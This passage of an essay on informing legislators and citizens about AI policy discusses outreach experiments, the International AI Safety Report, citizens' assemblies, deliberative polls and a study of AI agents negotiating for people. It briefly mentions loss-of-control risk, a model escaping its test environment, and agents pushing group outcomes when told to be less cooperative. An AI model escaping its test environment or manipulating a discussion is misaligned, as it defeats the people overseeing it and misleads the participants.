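Most of these officials (57%) didn't expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. The figures are also more than three years old. A newer survey, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, covers 129 state legislators in 44 states, but it examines whether AI is becoming a partisan issue. Support for regulating AI had risen fastest among Republican local officials, from 43% to 68% in a year. If the parties do divide over AI, the research on climate change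 suggests briefing both sides may not bring them together.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Advocates who want to brief legislators first have to get their attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested two ways of doing this. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI. The email had six versions, assigned at random. Each used one of the three approaches in the table and stressed either technological competition or ethics.

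| Approach | What the email offered | Engagement compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition | +34% |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet | +28% |
| Control | Background on the think tank | – |

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. The percentages are increases over the control group, so they don't mean that a third of the offices responded. Stories drew about as much engagement as facts, and emphasizing ethics worked about as well as emphasizing competition. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, which is a problem for anyone hoping to help the legislatures with the least access to expertise.

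The published abstract claims only that stories are as effective as facts at engaging legislators. In an article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the same two researchers call stories "just as persuasive" and write that they seem to help legislators learn quickly. The experiment measured neither persuasion nor learning. An advocate who read only the article might drop her fact sheet and expect a good story to win votes.

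*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Childcare is very different from AI, but the result shows that a message can attract a legislator's attention and still hurt the cause.

### What a briefing can change

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested briefings in an unnamed Southern state. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he randomly assigned each of about 75 legislators to briefings on four of 16 bills, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those of legislators who hadn't. Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) concludes that staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion all help legislators take positions.

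A briefing can also influence people who weren't in the room. The Niskanen Center describes another study, of legislators who moved to a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject, deferring to whoever had become best informed. So how an advocate explains loss of control to one member of a technology committee may affect several votes, for better if the explanation is accurate and for worse if it is exaggerated.

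None of this shows that the legislators understood the bills. A legislator might change her position because she followed the argument or because she trusted the person who made it. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask her afterwards what the bill does and why someone might oppose it.

Hearing more experts is one protection against a slanted briefing. The Senate AI Working Group brought more than 150 to its forums, including developers, academics, labour unions and civil rights leaders, and used what it heard in a policy roadmap. But when experts disagree, a legislator may learn little more than their conclusions. *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*, published by Rep. Min's office, describes a meeting where someone asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied,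 "I don't think it's going to kill us." Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns, but neither reply would help a legislator estimate the risk.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to give legislators a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them, but recommends no policies. It covers the factual claims, the evidence and the uncertainty, and some of what a legislator needs to judge the link between these and a particular measure, but governments have to supply the value premise themselves.

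The report's first edition, from January 2025, noted broad agreement that the AI of the time wasn't capable enough to cause loss of control. Experts disagreed about the following years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. This summary is much more useful than either of the replies to Congress, but a legislator still can't learn from it how many experts hold each view. And, as the studies of climate reports found, readers will attach very different numbers to a word like "likely".

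Some careful sentences are also easy to misremember. The summary of the 2026 edition reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A busy legislator might well repeat this as "the models help novices make weapons". That is a stronger claim than the developers' finding that their tests couldn't rule out the danger, though the finding is still a good reason for precautions.

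### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people more time than most legislators can spare. Its members, chosen largely by lot, study a subject, discuss it and agree on proposals. DemocracyNext, which works on such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. It worked like this:

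1. **Invitation.** The Federal Statistical Office picked 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to them, 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days.
2. **Lottery.** The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers. They adjusted each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.
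3. **Learning.** Experts gave talks and answered questions, and members also met two national legislators.
4. **Choosing issues.** Small groups named the problems that mattered most to them, and the assembly reduced eight clusters of problems to five issues.
5. **Proposals.** Members wrote and approved 20 proposals, editing the final wording together on a large screen.

The lottery corrected some of the bias in who volunteers. About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire and 37.5% of the final members. The lottery couldn't correct for things the questionnaire didn't cover, such as whether people who give up two weekends for AI are unusually worried or enthusiastic about it.

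The members proposed a federal office for AI, a label for human-made works and a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They proposed nothing aimed directly at loss of control, although 63% of those who answered the original questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer were as concerned about jobs. The preamble to the proposals, based on members' closing remarks, calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but the members attached no measure to this value premise.

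The talks may help explain this. According to the EPFL AI Center, the opening talk covered AI's history, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Someone who had spent those four days learning about capability tests might have proposed a rule about them.

### A county's rules for its own AI

The following spring, an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had the narrower job of advising the county on its own use of AI. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran it, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses, hoping to find 40 members, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. In the end, 29 residents took part. They each received $500 and did roughly 40 hours of work over three weekends, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*.

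KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the members learned by questioning experts, studying a list of the AI tools the county already used, and acting out scenes. In one scene, an AI phone operator didn't understand that a caller was reporting a heart attack. In reality, people still answer the county's emergency calls, with a tool that suggests questions. Like campaigners' vivid stories, such scenes don't show how likely a failure is.

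A recommendation needed 80% of the votes to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted people to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's systems. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees rather than a replacement for whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one too few.

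In one session, members discussed how many mistakes an AI system could make before the county should stop using it. One group suggested an error rate above 15%, and others wanted something closer to 5%. Nobody can choose between those figures on values alone, because the right threshold depends on what the system does and how often county employees make the same mistakes. A 10% error rate might be excellent for sorting emails but terrible for emergency calls. Members would have needed this information about each system to set a sensible threshold. They later recommended that the oversight board classify systems by risk.

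Some members' opinions became less one-sided. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to see that it could help with things like translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who liked AI, gave more weight to its social effects. These changes are encouraging, but KNKX doesn't report any measurement of how the group as a whole changed.

### How a deliberative poll measures change

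A deliberative poll is designed to measure that. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, is the best-known advocate of the method. In outline:

1. Researchers recruit a representative sample and ask its members for their opinions.
2. They ask a control group the same questions.
3. The sample reads a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside reviewers have checked for balance.
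4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts.
5. Both groups answer the original questions again. The control group hasn't deliberated.

The researchers can then calculate:

**Effect of deliberating = change among participants − change in the control group**

Suppose support for a testing law rises from 50% to 62% among participants in a deliberative poll, and from 50% to 53% in the control group because of something in the news. The estimated effect of the deliberation is then nine points. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, a deliberative poll aims to find out what people would think if they had studied the question. The result is still an opinion, and participants may change their minds because they learned something or because the briefing steered them.

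The lab has run several of these polls on AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that help decide things like who gets a job or a home. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, so citizens can spend a weekend discussing a rule that legislators soon repeal.

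AI companies have paid for other deliberative forums. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. The forum was a joint project with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them do medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

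The lab's report of June 2026 compares this forum with earlier ones that Meta had organised. Participants generally thought AI's effect on their lives was more positive after deliberating than before. In Brazil in 2023, for example, the share who thought it positive rose from 77.6% to 81.7%, though this rise includes any change that would have happened without the forum. Americans were the least positive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) writes that the share of Americans who thought the effect positive fell by 9.7 percentage points between the 2023 and 2025 forums, from 54.4% to 47.2%. Those two figures are 7.2 points apart, so a journalist who copied the sentence without checking the subtraction would repeat the mistake.

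### Whether participants learned anything

Organisers could test members' knowledge with a short quiz before and after an assembly, but they often don't. The Swiss assembly's final report gives no knowledge scores. Its exit survey, which 39 of the 40 members completed, asked how the process had gone and whether their attitudes had changed. On average, members were more favourable to AI by the end. They rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that the speakers seemed fair, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out.

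Chang, Ciesla and colleagues at Stanford (2024) devote a chapter of *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* to what participants in Meta's 2023 forum learned, and compare them with a control group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after a later forum. Using a chatbot may teach people something about AI, though not much about whether a developer should test its next chatbot for dangerous abilities.

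Someone may also pass a multiple-choice quiz on what a language model is without knowing why anyone wants to regulate it. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of people who read about bills with a chatbot's help, used a harder test. Some participants had an ordinary chatbot, and others had one that could answer from several perspectives. After each task, both groups had to explain in their own words what the proposed law was about, name two of its important provisions, and say who it might affect and how.

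Organisers of an assembly on AI safety could use the same method for all five parts of a justification. They might ask members, for example, how sure the experts are about a danger and how a law would reduce it. Two independent markers could compare the answers with the briefing. If most members answered well, that would be strong evidence that people without technical training can follow the case, even if they then vote against it.

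### Who writes the briefing, and who is missing

The most common objection to these forums is that whoever writes the briefing controls the result. For the companies' forum, academics and nonprofits checked the material for balance, which helps. But some of the same people also sat on the expert panels, so participants had little chance of hearing an argument that all the reviewers had overlooked. A better check would be to have a known critic of the sponsors write part of the briefing, much as AIPI let an opponent of SB 1047 help word its poll.

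The choice of question can matter even more. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions for the companies' forum: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Balanced answers to those questions won't show whether the public would prefer companies to slow down. In Snohomish County, one member complained that the facilitators kept steering discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. The member and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the organisers agreed to print them as an appendix, a sensible compromise that let readers see what the agenda had left out.

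Critics also object that the groups are tiny. For a random sample of n people, the margin of error on a percentage is roughly:

**Margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √n**

The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 202 people, 16 for 40 and 19 for 29. The true error is probably larger, because people who accept such an invitation differ from those who ignore it. An assembly's vote is therefore a poor estimate of what the whole population would think after studying the subject. Supporters can reply that an assembly's job is to produce reasons and proposals, and that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. If so, politicians shouldn't cite the percentage as the will of the people.

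The hardest objection is that people who don't take part, such as voters who didn't attend the four-day Swiss assembly, remain as uninformed as before. One reply is that news coverage can spread the members' reasons as well as their conclusions. Another is that a voter can defer to people like herself who have studied the matter and have no commercial interest in it. This could be quite valuable in AI policy, where so many of the experts work for AI companies. But the voter would still be relying on other people's judgment, which is only as good as the briefing they received.

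Kris Rose, who used to work on Meta's forums, adds that public participation builds trust. He cites a finding by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that the government's new ways of consulting people raised trust in it from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also elected a new government and went through a pandemic in those years, so consultation can't explain the whole increase. O'Neill would point out that more trust is an improvement only if the government deserves it.

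Some of these problems shrink if assemblies do only what they are good at. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that they set out what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions respected this. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, and officials would handle emergencies within limits an assembly had set in advance. For example, an assembly could discuss beforehand how much disruption to hospitals or businesses would be acceptable when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. Citizens can answer that without knowing how a model escaped its test environment. They would still need some facts, such as how many hospitals rely on the model, so questions of value can never be fully separated from questions that require expertise.

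### Letting AI agents speak for people

Assemblies are too slow and expensive to run for every AI policy. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a substitute in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. In the experiment, 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities, such as different protections for privacy.

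| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent argued for her | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but they liked speaking for themselves best. No participant talked to another human, though anyone who reads only that "direct discussion" won will probably picture a room full of citizens. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an imagined discussion with other humans to using an agent.

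According to the abstract, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. This is the highest of three figures and comes from a questionnaire after each process. Agents closed 53% of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points) on the ten-point scale in the table, and about 40% on the ratings people gave during the discussions. On fairness, agents did almost as well as direct discussion.

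In 1,000 simulated discussions of an open question, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to make them disagree. In almost 6,000 more simulations, an agent moved the group closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude prevailed more often than those running on other models. A wealthy lobby would soon learn to use the most effective model and the least cooperative instructions. About 80% of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about that kind of manipulation.

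Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could join discussions that rely on information companies and governments can't share. This would be attractive in a case like the secret cryptographic weaknesses, where a citizen's agent could examine the evidence and report whether it justified a faster switch. But the citizen would get only a verdict, from a model probably owned by one of the companies whose evidence it was judging. The experiment measured satisfaction, fairness and changes in people's budgets, but didn't test whether anyone understood the policies better.

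### Explanations that help people hold power to account

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks people designing an explanation should first ask what it will let its audience do. Her *Beyond Transparency* is about algorithms that governments use to make decisions. One of her examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. In its first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. The government didn't explain how it used the tool or show the students any evidence.

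One kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes what would have changed the result. For instance, a student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she hadn't published a particular post. That is useful to her, but it also teaches her to obey a rule she can't examine. Pamuk compares this to parents learning from a child protection algorithm what they must do to keep their child. The explanation helps them get what they want while giving the state power over how they live.

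Full transparency would mean publishing how the model works and which factors weigh most. Pamuk thinks this mainly empowers AI experts, because nobody else can interpret the details. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so they depend on specialists, sometimes from the company that built the system. Those specialists have their own interests and choose what to tell the public. Pamuk doesn't oppose transparency, but thinks it needs other checks too.

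She proposes a system-level justification, in which the officials responsible explain what the system is for, why they set it up to pursue that goal, how well it does so, and who gains and who loses. The public can then judge the system by standards set through politics. In the visa case, people wouldn't need to know how the model weighs each word to ask whether the government should revoke visas over social media posts at all, and how many mistakes it is willing to accept.

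Pamuk objects that Rawls's approach, which asks what idealised, reasonable citizens could accept, leaves real citizens as passive recipients of reasons. She prefers that officials defend their decisions in public, with reasons that may be partisan, and that citizens question and can punish them. A law can then rest on a disputed forecast about AI, as long as the officials who rely on it have to answer for it. But a majority could impose a badly reasoned law and stay in power after the next election.

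Pamuk's questions also suit AI safety measures, though she isn't writing about them. A regulator who approves a frontier model after testing could publish every test result, but few voters would learn much from them. Voters would be helped more by knowing how much risk the regulator had accepted, who chose that level, and who would suffer and who would lose their job if it was wrong. Officials would still decide which facts to include in this explanation, so independent experts would need to see the test results and be free to contradict the officials.

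The members of the Snohomish County assembly seem to have wanted this kind of explanation. When they saw the list of AI tools the county was already using, Moralez complained that officials had made many decisions without giving residents a say. Over the three weekends, the assembly heard from professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. Nobody from the county government explained why it had chosen those tools, because the county executive had kept county staff away to protect the assembly's independence.
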